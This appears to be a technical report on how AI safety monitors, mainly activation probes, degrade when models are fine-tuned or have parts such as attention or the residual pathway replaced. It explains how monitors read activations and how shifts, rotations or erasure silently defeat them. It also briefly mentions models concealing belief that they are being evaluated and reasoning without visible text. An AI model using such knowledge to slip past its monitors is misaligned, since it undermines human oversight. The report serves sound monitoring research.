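# How long AI monitoring tools stay useful as models are changed part by part

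## What monitors read, and what it means for one to stay useful

In AI safety, a monitor is a tool that reads a language model's text, internal activations or weights to flag things such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or a model copied from a rival developer. Developers usually build and test a monitor against one version of a model. They may then train the model further on new data, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or replace one of its parts with a newer design, often without updating the monitor. A monitor left unchanged while its model changes is called a frozen monitor. Whether it keeps working depends on which quantity it reads, called its monitor input, and how the change affects that quantity.

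### From prompt to answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of vectors. Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock?" A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed list. An embedding table then maps each number to a vector, typically a list of several thousand values. After that, the model works only with these vectors, one per token.

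The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, carries information between tokens. For the token "lock", the model computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that token and the ones before it. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one, then uses those weights to blend the tokens' value vectors. The vector at "lock" can then include the information that "pick" came earlier, so the topic is burglary or locksmithing, not canals. The second part, the feed-forward network, then works on each token separately. It consists of many small units called neurons. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes it, a neuron adds its activation, multiplied by one fixed vector, to the residual stream.

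The residual stream is the running vector that each layer receives and passes on. Attention and the feed-forward network both add to it and leave what was there in place, so that after layer ℓ the vector for a token is

x(ℓ) = embedding + everything that attention added in layers 1 to ℓ + everything that the feed-forward networks added in layers 1 to ℓ.

A monitor that reads x at layer 20 can therefore receive different input after a change to the tokeniser, the embedding table or any part of the first 20 layers. If the text stays the same, changes confined to layer 21 or above don't affect the monitor's input.

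After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models write out their reasoning this way before they write the answer.

Monitors read at different points along this path:

- Probes, which are small classifiers, read activations, usually the residual stream at one or more layers.
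- Text classifiers read the prompt, the answer or both. Many are language models in their own right.
- Reasoning monitors read the written reasoning that comes before the answer.
- Fingerprints, which serve to identify a model or its descendants, come from the weights, from activations or from the model's behaviour on chosen prompts.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes a trade-off between text classifiers and probes. A text classifier is easier to reuse across models, because every model takes in and produces text, but it cannot read the model's internal state before the output. A probe can read that state, but it depends on how one particular checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) arranges its activations.

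Interest in activations has grown because text may be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team worries "black-box" monitoring of outputs and written reasoning will degrade as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no visible reasoning. Lindsey concludes that "white-box" monitoring, which inspects activations directly, has become more urgent. If developers follow that advice, more of their monitoring will depend on activations, the input most specific to one checkpoint.

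### How a probe turns activations into an alarm

The simplest probe is linear. It holds a list of weights w, as long as the activation vector x, and a single number b called the bias. Its score is

score = w·x + b,

where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With vectors of only three numbers, let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −1 and x = (1.2, 0.3, 0.8). The score is 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.5. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x lies along it. If an update to the model moves the same prompt's activation to (0.7, 0.6, 0.8), the frozen probe's score drops to 0.2, although the prompt has not changed by a letter.

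To find w and b, developers collect prompts that people or other models have labelled harmful or benign, run them through the model and save the activations. They then fit the probe so that harmful prompts score high and benign ones low. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained this way at Google DeepMind on activations from a layer in the middle of the model. The sigmoid function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the system acts when that value exceeds a threshold. Developers fit the probe and choose the layer and threshold using one version of the model.

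A prompt has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for reducing many vectors to one verdict. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt. Others average over all the tokens, which works badly when a short harmful passage sits inside a long document, because the harmless text outweighs it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, addresses this with a moving average. At each token, the new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the verdict depends on the highest value the average reaches. Such rules are part of the monitor too, and they operate on tokens, so a new tokeniser that splits the same sentence into more tokens would make the moving average cover less text, even if w still pointed in a useful direction.

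Some tools read activations without linear probes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in plain words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions turned up cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Unlike probes, these tools need no labelled examples. But both copies start from the target model and learn from its activations, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to be less sensitive than a probe to changes in that model.

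### Thresholds, errors and AUROC

Ten invented prompts, five harmful and five benign, are enough to show how people measure a monitor's performance. The monitor raises an alarm for any prompt that scores above 0.

| Prompts | Scores with the original model | Scores after an update lowers each by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.1, 2.4, 1.6, 0.7, −0.4 | 1.1, 0.4, −0.4, −1.3, −2.4 |
| Benign | 1.2, −0.2, −0.9, −1.5, −2.3 | −0.8, −2.2, −2.9, −3.5, −4.3 |

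With the original model, the monitor catches four of the five harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 80%. It raises a false alarm on one of the five benign prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. These two rates at the fixed threshold are the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold to 1.4 would remove the false alarm but would also lower the true-positive rate to 60%.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. The prompts in the table form 25 harmful-benign pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

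In the right-hand column, the prompts are in the same order as before, so the AUROC is still 0.88, but the monitor now catches two harmful prompts instead of four. Anyone who checked only the AUROC after this update would not notice the drop. A change can also raise all the scores instead of lowering them, in which case the monitor misses fewer harmful prompts but produces many more false alarms.

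False alarms matter more in practice than a balanced example suggests, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% will raise about 10,000 false alarms to find at most 100 real cases. Kramár and colleagues account for this when choosing a threshold. Their formula gives a weight of 5 to the rate of missed attacks and a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic. False alarms on benign security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, get a weight of only 2 because the developers can tolerate a few of them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reject ordinary AUROC for a similar reason, as they found it an unreliable guide to performance at low false-positive rates. They use a version that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to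 the lower rates.

A monitor stays fully useful only if it still ranks harmful cases above benign ones and its old threshold still gives acceptable error rates. An operator can often fix a threshold that no longer works by resetting it on fresh data. Losing the ranking is worse, because changing the threshold can't restore it.

### Probes in current use

Developers want probes mainly because they add little to the cost of running a model. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. A probe adds almost nothing, because it reads activations the model has already computed to answer. In their tests on requests for help with biological weapons, the moving-average probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. The study used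 models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and nobody had yet attacked the probes directly, so the results were promising but did not establish that the probes were ready for use.

Google soon deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, and Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the deployment. They tested probes on cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best came close to the accuracy of a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Even with the underlying model held fixed, the probes had clear weaknesses on inputs unlike their training data, especially very long prompts.

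*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system from Anthropic that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the existing service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

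This design shows how a model change could spread through a system with several monitors. If Anthropic fine-tuned Sonnet 4.5 and left everything else alone, the Haiku-based classifier would go on reading text much as before. The probe would receive altered activations, because it saves compute by reusing the model's own and is therefore exposed to every change in the model. If its scores fell, fewer harmful exchanges would reach the classifier, and those that did would carry a lower probe score into the weighted sum. If its scores rose, the classifier would have to process more exchanges, and the system would save less compute.

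Anthropic will probably come to rely more on activations. Lindsey writes that the company needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both training and deployment. He adds that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within about 18 months.

### Weight updates, component changes and two ways to fail

Developers change models in two broad ways. A weight update changes the model's numbers but keeps the shape of its parts. Examples are fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Duan's definition of an update requires the same architecture and the same tokeniser interface, so that layer 12 of the new model still corresponds to layer 12 of the old one. The definition includes LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices that developers train in place of the full weights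 and can later merge into them. A frozen probe always runs after a weight update, but it is unclear whether its score still means anything.

A component change alters the design of a part, such as the attention mechanism, the tokeniser or the residual pathway. After such a change, the probe may not run at all. If the new residual stream has 4,000 numbers per token and w has 3,000, the product w·x is undefined. If the designers replace attention but keep the old width, the probe will still run, but its output may no longer track harm. This second case is arguably more dangerous because there is no error message to alert the operator. Component changes also tend to involve weight updates, because a model generally needs more training to work well with a new part.

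Under either kind of change, a monitor's performance can fall gradually or abruptly. In gradual decay, it falls roughly in proportion to the size of the change, so an operator who checks occasionally has a fair chance of noticing in time. In abrupt failure, a small change makes the monitor unusable or unable to run. Telling the two apart requires a way to measure the size of a change, and no single measure is obviously right. Developers could use the number of training steps, the distance between old and new weights, or the distance between old and new activations on the same prompts. An adapter that holds a tiny fraction of a model's weights is a small change by weight count but may have a large effect on activations.

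"Unusable" also needs a stated limit. Duan treats a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as no longer usable, whatever its starting point, and separately records any fall of 0.05 or more. A frozen monitor is stale if it has fallen below such a limit after an update. The two criteria can give different results. A probe that falls from 0.98 to 0.90 is still usable, while one that falls from 0.76 to 0.69 is stale, even though it lost slightly less. Because a probe can fall below the limit without a sudden collapse, a count of stale monitors isn't enough to show whether decay is gradual or abrupt. Showing that requires measurements at several sizes of change, and at the threshold the monitor actually uses.

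## Which parts of language models have been replaced, and which have lasted

Since 2017, developers have replaced the whole design of language models once. Every later change has affected only one or a few parts.

Before 2017, the leading systems for translation and many other language tasks were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward, so information about the first word passes through every later step. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention to move information directly between any two tokens. Sasha Rush, who worked on machine translation at the time, recalls in Stanford's *Podcast episode* that transformers were "obviously useful right away" because they improved translation by a sizable amount. Within about two years, transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 had replaced recurrent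 networks in most language research. A classifier trained on a recurrent network's hidden state could not be reused on a transformer, which has no equivalent state.

AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka concludes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that the transformer block is "still changing, but in fairly targeted ways" and that the basic recipe still comes from the original GPT. Many of these changes spread through Llama, the open model family that Meta launched in 2023. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open models, notes that Llama combined choices from earlier papers and then became a widely used base for later models. Google's PaLM had used several of the same choices in 2022, including rotary positions and gated activations, according to lecture slides in SFU NatLang Lab's *Modern LLM Architecture* (2026). A design can therefore exist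 for years before most developers adopt it, and the date of adoption is the one that matters for monitors.

### Normalisation, positions and activation functions

Normalisation rescales a vector so that its values stay in a manageable range. Its position within the layer has changed. If F stands for either attention or the feed-forward network, the 2017 transformer and GPT-2 (2019) update the residual stream x as follows:

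2017 transformer: new x = norm(x + F(x))

GPT-2: new x = x + F(norm(x))

Only GPT-2's version, known as pre-norm, leaves the residual stream as a plain running sum. Pre-norm, "a clear winner" according to lecture slides from IIT Delhi, became standard. Developers also replaced the original formula, LayerNorm, with RMSNorm, which takes less computation because it doesn't subtract the mean.

Recent models again differ in where they place normalisation. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) contrasts GPT-2 and Pythia, which normalise before each part (pre-norm), with OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which normalise after each part and also normalise the queries and keys inside attention. Some 2026 models, such as Domyn Edge, normalise both before and after. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) trained 26 comparable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to test normalisation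 and three other choices, because major recent releases still differ on them.

Position encoding gives the model information about word order. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so position enters the residual stream at the start. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between them depends on the distance between the two tokens. Most open models had adopted RoPE by 2023. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) observes that models with RoPE often generalise poorly to texts longer than those they were trained on, while models with no position encoding handle longer texts better but perform worse overall. Many developers now combine the two approaches. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, uses RoPE in layers that cover only nearby text and no position encoding in layers that cover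 the whole text.

Activation functions determine how strongly a neuron responds to its input. GPT-2's function, GELU, transforms one number at a time. Its replacement in many later models, SwiGLU, computes two versions of the input and multiplies them, so that one acts as a gate on the other. This requires an extra weight matrix in each feed-forward network. The gains from gated functions are small, according to the IIT Delhi slides, but SwiGLU has remained a common choice since Llama.

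### Attention and its memory

Attention has changed more than any other part, mostly to save memory. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, so it takes up a lot of memory when an agent works through hundreds of thousands of them.

In the original multi-head attention, many attention calculations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. A typical model has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, which cuts the cache of keys and values to a quarter of its size. The Llama models show roughly when grouped-query attention replaced the original design. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) records that Llama 2 (2023) used grouped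 queries only in its 70-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 (2024) used them at every size. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed vector per token and expands it into keys and values when needed.

Other designs reduce the amount of text that each layer covers. Sliding-window layers attend only to recent tokens, often the last few hundred or few thousand. DeepSeek Sparse Attention uses a small scoring network, the indexer, to select the most relevant earlier tokens, commonly 2,048, and ignores the rest. Linear-attention and state-space layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, which they update at each token as a recurrent network does. Developers usually mix these layers with ordinary attention because a fixed-size summary loses detail.

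In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts how many of 138 models, most of them recent, use each design. One model can fall into several categories. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives appear in 96 models, sliding windows in 46, and latent attention in 36. Classic multi-head attention is the main mechanism in only four. Thirty-one models combine attention with linear or state-space layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention.

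The two smallest models in Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026, save memory by sharing keys and values across layers. The smallest, E2B, has 35 layers, and only the first 15 compute their own keys and values. Each of the other 20 reuses those of the nearest earlier layer that computes its own and has the same attention type (sliding-window or full). All 35 layers still compute their own queries, so each can weight the shared values differently. Raschka puts the saving at 2.7 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.

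These two small models also have per-layer embeddings. After the feed-forward step, each layer adds a small vector that depends on the token and the layer. This vector is a third kind of contribution to the residual stream, besides those of attention and the feed-forward network.

DeepSeek V4, also from April 2026, shortens the cache by merging tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two types of layer that alternate through most of the model. Heavily compressed attention merges each run of 128 tokens into a single entry, using a weighted average with learned weights, so a text of about a million tokens shrinks to roughly 8,000 entries. It then attends to all of them. Compressed sparse attention merges far fewer tokens at a time and uses an indexer to choose which entries to attend to. Both types also keep a short window of recent, uncompressed tokens. For a text of one million tokens, the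 larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

### From dense layers to experts

In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network of each layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides that network into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model have far more weights without a matching increase in computation.

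Mixture-of-experts layers took a long time to spread. Researchers tested them on language modelling and translation in 2017, and Switch Transformers later simplified the method by choosing one expert per token. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) finds that the number of open mixture-of-experts models rose sharply only after Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. By 2026, most of the largest open models used the design. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer and uses seven for each token, so 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active at a time. Many smaller models remain dense, partly because mixtures of experts are harder to fine-tune.

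### The residual pathway

The residual connection was the most stable part until 2026, when several developers began to change it. Its rule is new x = x + F(x). *mHC* (2025), a DeepSeek paper, describes it as a standard established over the past decade, which makes it older than the transformer.

Hyper-connections, which researchers proposed in 2024, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. DeepSeek V4 carries four. Each layer updates them by the rule

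new X = B·X + C·F(A·X),

where X holds all the streams. A combines them into one vector of normal width, F is the usual attention or feed-forward calculation, and C distributes the result across the streams. B mixes the existing streams with one another. The model computes all three sets of weights afresh for each token from the current streams.

In a toy case, two streams hold one number each, 2 and 6. A averages them, so the layer receives 4. The layer returns 3. B keeps three quarters of each stream and adds a quarter of the other, which turns 2 and 6 into 3 and 5. C then adds the layer's whole output to the first mixed stream and half of it to the second, so the new streams hold 6 and 6.5.

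The original hyper-connections put no limits on B, so repeated mixing over many layers could amplify or shrink the signal, and DeepSeek found that training often became unstable. Its version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. Mixing then redistributes what the streams hold without changing their total, which stays at 8 in the toy case. DeepSeek enforces the rule approximately by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The method added 6.7% to training time in DeepSeek's tests.

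In V4-Pro, each of the four residual streams has 7,168 numbers per token, for a total of 28,672. The model starts by copying the token's embedding into all four streams and merges them before predicting the next token, as Raschka explains. Having four streams matters for monitoring because most interpretability techniques assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out.

Attention residuals change the pathway differently, by giving each layer a weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs. The model computes the weights separately for each token. To save memory, developers usually group layers into blocks, keep an ordinary running sum inside each block and apply the weights between blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose blocks each span four transformer layers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has eight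 blocks across its 93 layers.

Both designs spread quickly. In *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of model designs, the families that adopted multiple residual streams after DeepSeek V4 include Motif 3, GLM, Qwen, Tencent Hy4 and ERNIE. Kimi, Inkling 2 and AliceAI use attention residuals. Nine families adopted one of the two designs in under eight months, although some have changed only one model and most open models still have a single stream.

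Another recent change, the looped transformer, keeps the same parts but passes each token through the same layers more than once. The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018, and several open models adopted it in the second half of 2026. Nanbeige 4.2 runs its 22 layers twice. GLM-5.4, from November, runs layers 27 to 54 twice and the rest once. In GLM-5.4, "the activation at layer 30" is ambiguous because the layer produces one on each pass.

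### Replacing a part after training

Most of these changes came in newly trained models, whose activations would have differed from their predecessors' anyway. A few developers have instead replaced parts of an already trained model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, from Kimi K3, converting its 24 full-attention layers to sparse attention. It kept the attention design of the other 69 layers and the residual design. Naive-N0.5-Flash, also from 2026, derives from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 but uses sparse attention in place of that model's global attention layers.

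The residual pathway may be convertible too. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo and Cai, 2026) proposes a variant that combines the change each part of a layer makes, instead of the accumulated states, and reports that ordinary fine-tuning can convert an existing model to this design. But conversion doesn't always work as well as training from scratch. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers got better results from training a looped model from scratch than from adapting a finished one.

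A converted model may keep the original's width, vocabulary and number of layers, in which case a frozen probe would still run on it.

### How long parts last

The table summarises the main changes and the typical time before a newer design took over. It also covers probes on the residual stream and fingerprints taken from the weights. After any of these changes, a text classifier still receives text in the same format, but a new model may write differently.

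| Part | Older and newer design | When the newer design spread | Effect on a probe's input | Effect on a weight fingerprint's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement of normalisation | After each addition; before each part | 2019, after about 2 years | Same shape, different scale | Shapes mostly unchanged |
| Normalisation formula | LayerNorm; RMSNorm | 2023, after about 6 years | Same shape, values may shift | Some small vectors disappear |
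| Position encoding | Learned or fixed vectors; RoPE | 2023, after about 6 years | Same shape, no position vector in the initial sum | Any learned position table disappears |
| Activation function | GELU; SwiGLU | 2023, after about 5 years | Same shape, neurons contribute differently | An extra matrix in each layer |
| Attention heads | Multi-head; grouped-query | 2024, after about 7 years | Same shape, altered attention contributions | Smaller key and value matrices |
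| Reach of attention | Full; sparse or mixed with linear layers | 2025–26, still partial | Same shape, different information from earlier text | New matrices, and some old ones disappear |
| Feed-forward network | Dense; mixture of experts | 2024 for large models, after about 7 years | Same shape, contributions from only a few experts | Many small matrices replace a few large ones |
| Vocabulary | About 32,000 tokens in Llama 2; about 128,000 in Llama 3 | 2024 in the Llama family | Same text gives a different number of vectors | Embedding table changes shape |
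| Residual pathway | One stream; several streams or attention residuals | From April 2026, still a minority | Several vectors, or no single running sum | Extra mixing weights |

Six rows show a completed change across much of the field: the two for normalisation, and those for position encoding, activation functions, attention heads and the feed-forward network. The older designs lasted between two and seven years, with a median of six. Each span runs from the older design's first use in transformers to the year when leading open models had largely replaced it. That end year is a matter of judgement, and a different choice could change a span by about a year. The spans are not independent, because Llama popularised several new designs at once. These figures cover only completed changes, so they leave out the most durable parts. Subword tokenisers, attention in at least some layers and next-token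 prediction have all lasted since the first GPT models.

A monitor's operator probably cares more about how often one developer changes its own line of models. There the intervals are much shorter. Many lines in Raschka's gallery had at least two releases in 2026 with different designs for attention, the residual pathway or the arrangement of layers. For ten of them, the list below gives the time from the first release of one design to the first release of the next, counting only intervals that began and ended within the year:

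- DeepSeek V4 to V4.1-Flash: 4.6 months
- Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro: 3.3 months
- GLM-5 to 5.2, then to 5.3-Flash, then to 5.4: 4.1, 2.3 and 2.9 months
- MiniMax M3 to M3.1-Flash: 4.2 months
- Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: 6.3 months
- Tencent Hy3-preview to Hy4-preview: 4.2 months
- Ling 2.5 to 3.0 Flash, then to 3.1 Flash: 5.6 and 2.3 months
- Inkling to Inkling 2 Small: 3.9 months
- Nanbeige 4.1 to 4.2, then to 4.3: 5.3 and 3.1 months
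- Step 3.5 Flash to Step-5 Preview: 7.6 months

The median of these 14 intervals is about four months. This is a low estimate for developers in general because it covers only lines that changed and leaves out intervals that had not ended. Xiaomi, for instance, kept the same text design from MiMo-V2.5 in April to MiMo-V2.6 in September. Some of the releases also differ greatly in size from the model before them, so an operator might not adopt them. Still, the model under a monitor built for one of these ten lines could get a new component within a few months, even though typical designs in the field last for years.

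Within a line of models, the tokeniser seems to change less than attention does. DeepSeek V4 and V4.1-Flash both have vocabularies of 129,280 tokens, though their attention and residual designs differ.

### Closed models and a wager on the transformer

All these estimates rest on open-weight models, because the leading closed developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the full designs, weights or code of their main models. Raschka (2026) writes in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* that technical reports are often less detailed than they used to be, especially those from industry labs. For open models, he can fill many of the gaps from the released weights and code.

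GPT-6 Astra is an example of how little outsiders can establish about a model's design. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used looped layers for part of the model, which alarmed some safety experts because it might let a model do more of its reasoning without text. Raschka thinks the report is probably true but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would fit either a looped model or an ordinary model with more layers.

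The same secrecy complicates a public wager between Rush and Jonathan Frankle, another AI researcher. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still lead on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. Forecasters have mostly favoured Frankle, but with very different levels of confidence. A question on whether transformers would still lead on that date, listed beside Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), stood at 98% in November 2025. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that mirrors the wager, stood at 64% in April 2026. One trader there gave up on the "no" side because he expected researchers to largely abandon the search for new architectures for work on reinforcement learning.

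Frankle looks likely to win, since nearly every well-documented strong model still uses attention. But the outcome depends partly on what counts as transformer-like. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which works more like a recurrent network than the attention in the original 2017 transformer did. If a leading closed model used a similar mix, or departed further from the 2017 design, the public might not know.

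## How a weight update moves the directions a probe reads

If a weight update moves a prompt's activation from x to x′, a frozen probe's score w·x + b changes by

w·(x′ − x).

The bias b cancels out, so the change in score depends only on movement along w. Suppose w = (2, −1, 0.5). An update that adds (1, 0, 0) to the activation raises the score by 2. An update that adds (1, 2, 0) moves the activation more than twice as far but leaves the score the same, because 2 − 2 = 0. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, activations can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing a given linear probe's score.

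A model's outputs don't reliably show whether its activations have moved along w. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give the same output scores for every input, then under standard assumptions their final-layer activations are related by an affine map, which can shift, stretch and rotate a space. Suppose a model computes an output score as 3x₁ + x₂. If an update swaps x₁ and x₂ in every activation and swaps the weights 3 and 1 to match, the output stays the same, but a probe with w = (1, 0) now reads the old x₂ instead of x₁. A complete swap is unlikely because a real update starts from the old weights, but smaller changes of this kind could still alter a probe's scores without altering the model's text.

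### Shift, scaling, rotation and erasure

A two-dimensional example shows the main ways activations can change. Activations for harmful prompts scatter around the point (1, 0) and those for benign prompts around (−1, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the average score is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones. The separation, d′, is the gap between these averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Here d′ is 2. If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

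| Change to the activations | New centres (harmful; benign) | Average scores | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0); (−1, 0) | 1; −1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Shift by (0.5, 3) | (1.5, 3); (−0.5, 3) | 1.5; −0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Scaling by one half | (0.5, 0); (−0.5, 0) | 0.5; −0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 30° | (0.87, 0.5); (−0.87, −0.5) | 0.87; −0.87 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Erasure | (0, 0); (0, 0) | 0; 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

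A shift adds the same vector s to every activation and so adds w·s to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, as in the earlier ten-prompt example. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic produces roughly this kind of shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of random web text. The average difference in activations contained clear traces of the training topic, even though the text was unrelated to it. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed towards words such as "Culinary". Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this shift.

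Scaling multiplies every activation by the same number k, so the score becomes k(w·x) + b. The ranking again stays the same, but because b doesn't scale, a score can change sign. With b = −1, a prompt for which w·x = 1.8 scores 0.8 before its activation halves and −0.1 afterwards. Scaling some directions more than others can do more damage. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) simulated an update that shrank activations along an informative direction to 30% of their size and left the other directions unchanged. The AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.67.

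Changes in the length of activation vectors may be a minor part of what fine-tuning does. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) followed a model through seven rounds of fine-tuning and measured activations just before the output layer. More than 96% of the squared movement came from changes in the vectors' direction rather than their length. The study used only one training run per method, and a vector's direction can change through a shift as well as a rotation.

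Rotation changes the direction of the line from the benign centre to the harmful one. After a 30° rotation, the probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, because the rest of the difference is now perpendicular to w. The loss grows slowly at first. It is less than 2% at 10°, half at 60° and total at 90°. Beyond 90°, the probe ranks harmful prompts below benign ones.

Erasure removes the distinction itself, so no choice of w can recover it. Developers can tell erasure from rotation by training a new probe on the updated model. The new probe will work after a rotation but not after an erasure. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both outcomes in small models. Over 1,500 steps of further training, frozen probes fell almost to chance, but a suitable map from the new activations to the old ones restored them, which showed that the information was still there. In separate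 runs, Dingeto trained a model to make its activations easier to reconstruct from a description. New probes then failed too, although the model predicted text as well as before.

The map that restored Dingeto's probes combined a rotation with uneven stretching along some 16 to 64 directions. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance, and the rest required the stretching. Leask and Al Moubayed similarly find that simple transformations of the activation space partly explain why some probes perform poorly after fine-tuning.

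### Eight successors of four base models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether rotation harms a safety probe. The study began with four base models, which had not yet had chat training: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors with the same architecture and tokeniser. One is a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model. The other is the original developer's chat model.

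Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (safe) and "How can I kill a person?" (unsafe). The probes read the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer. In each of eight rounds, Tsatsos held out one group of related prompts for testing and trained on the other seven. The frozen probes then scored prompts in both successor models. A further test used 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't and 655 toxic ones, none of which were used in training.

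The rotation in the table is the angle between the old and new safety directions. A safety direction runs from a model's average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones. The last two columns give the change in AUROC when the frozen probe reads the successor instead of the base model.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Change on XSTest | Change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
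| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

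On the base models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest, so even the largest loss there, 0.011, was small. The angle did not predict the change in AUROC. Somewhat larger losses are still possible, because the XSTest set is small and the eight rounds share most of their training prompts.

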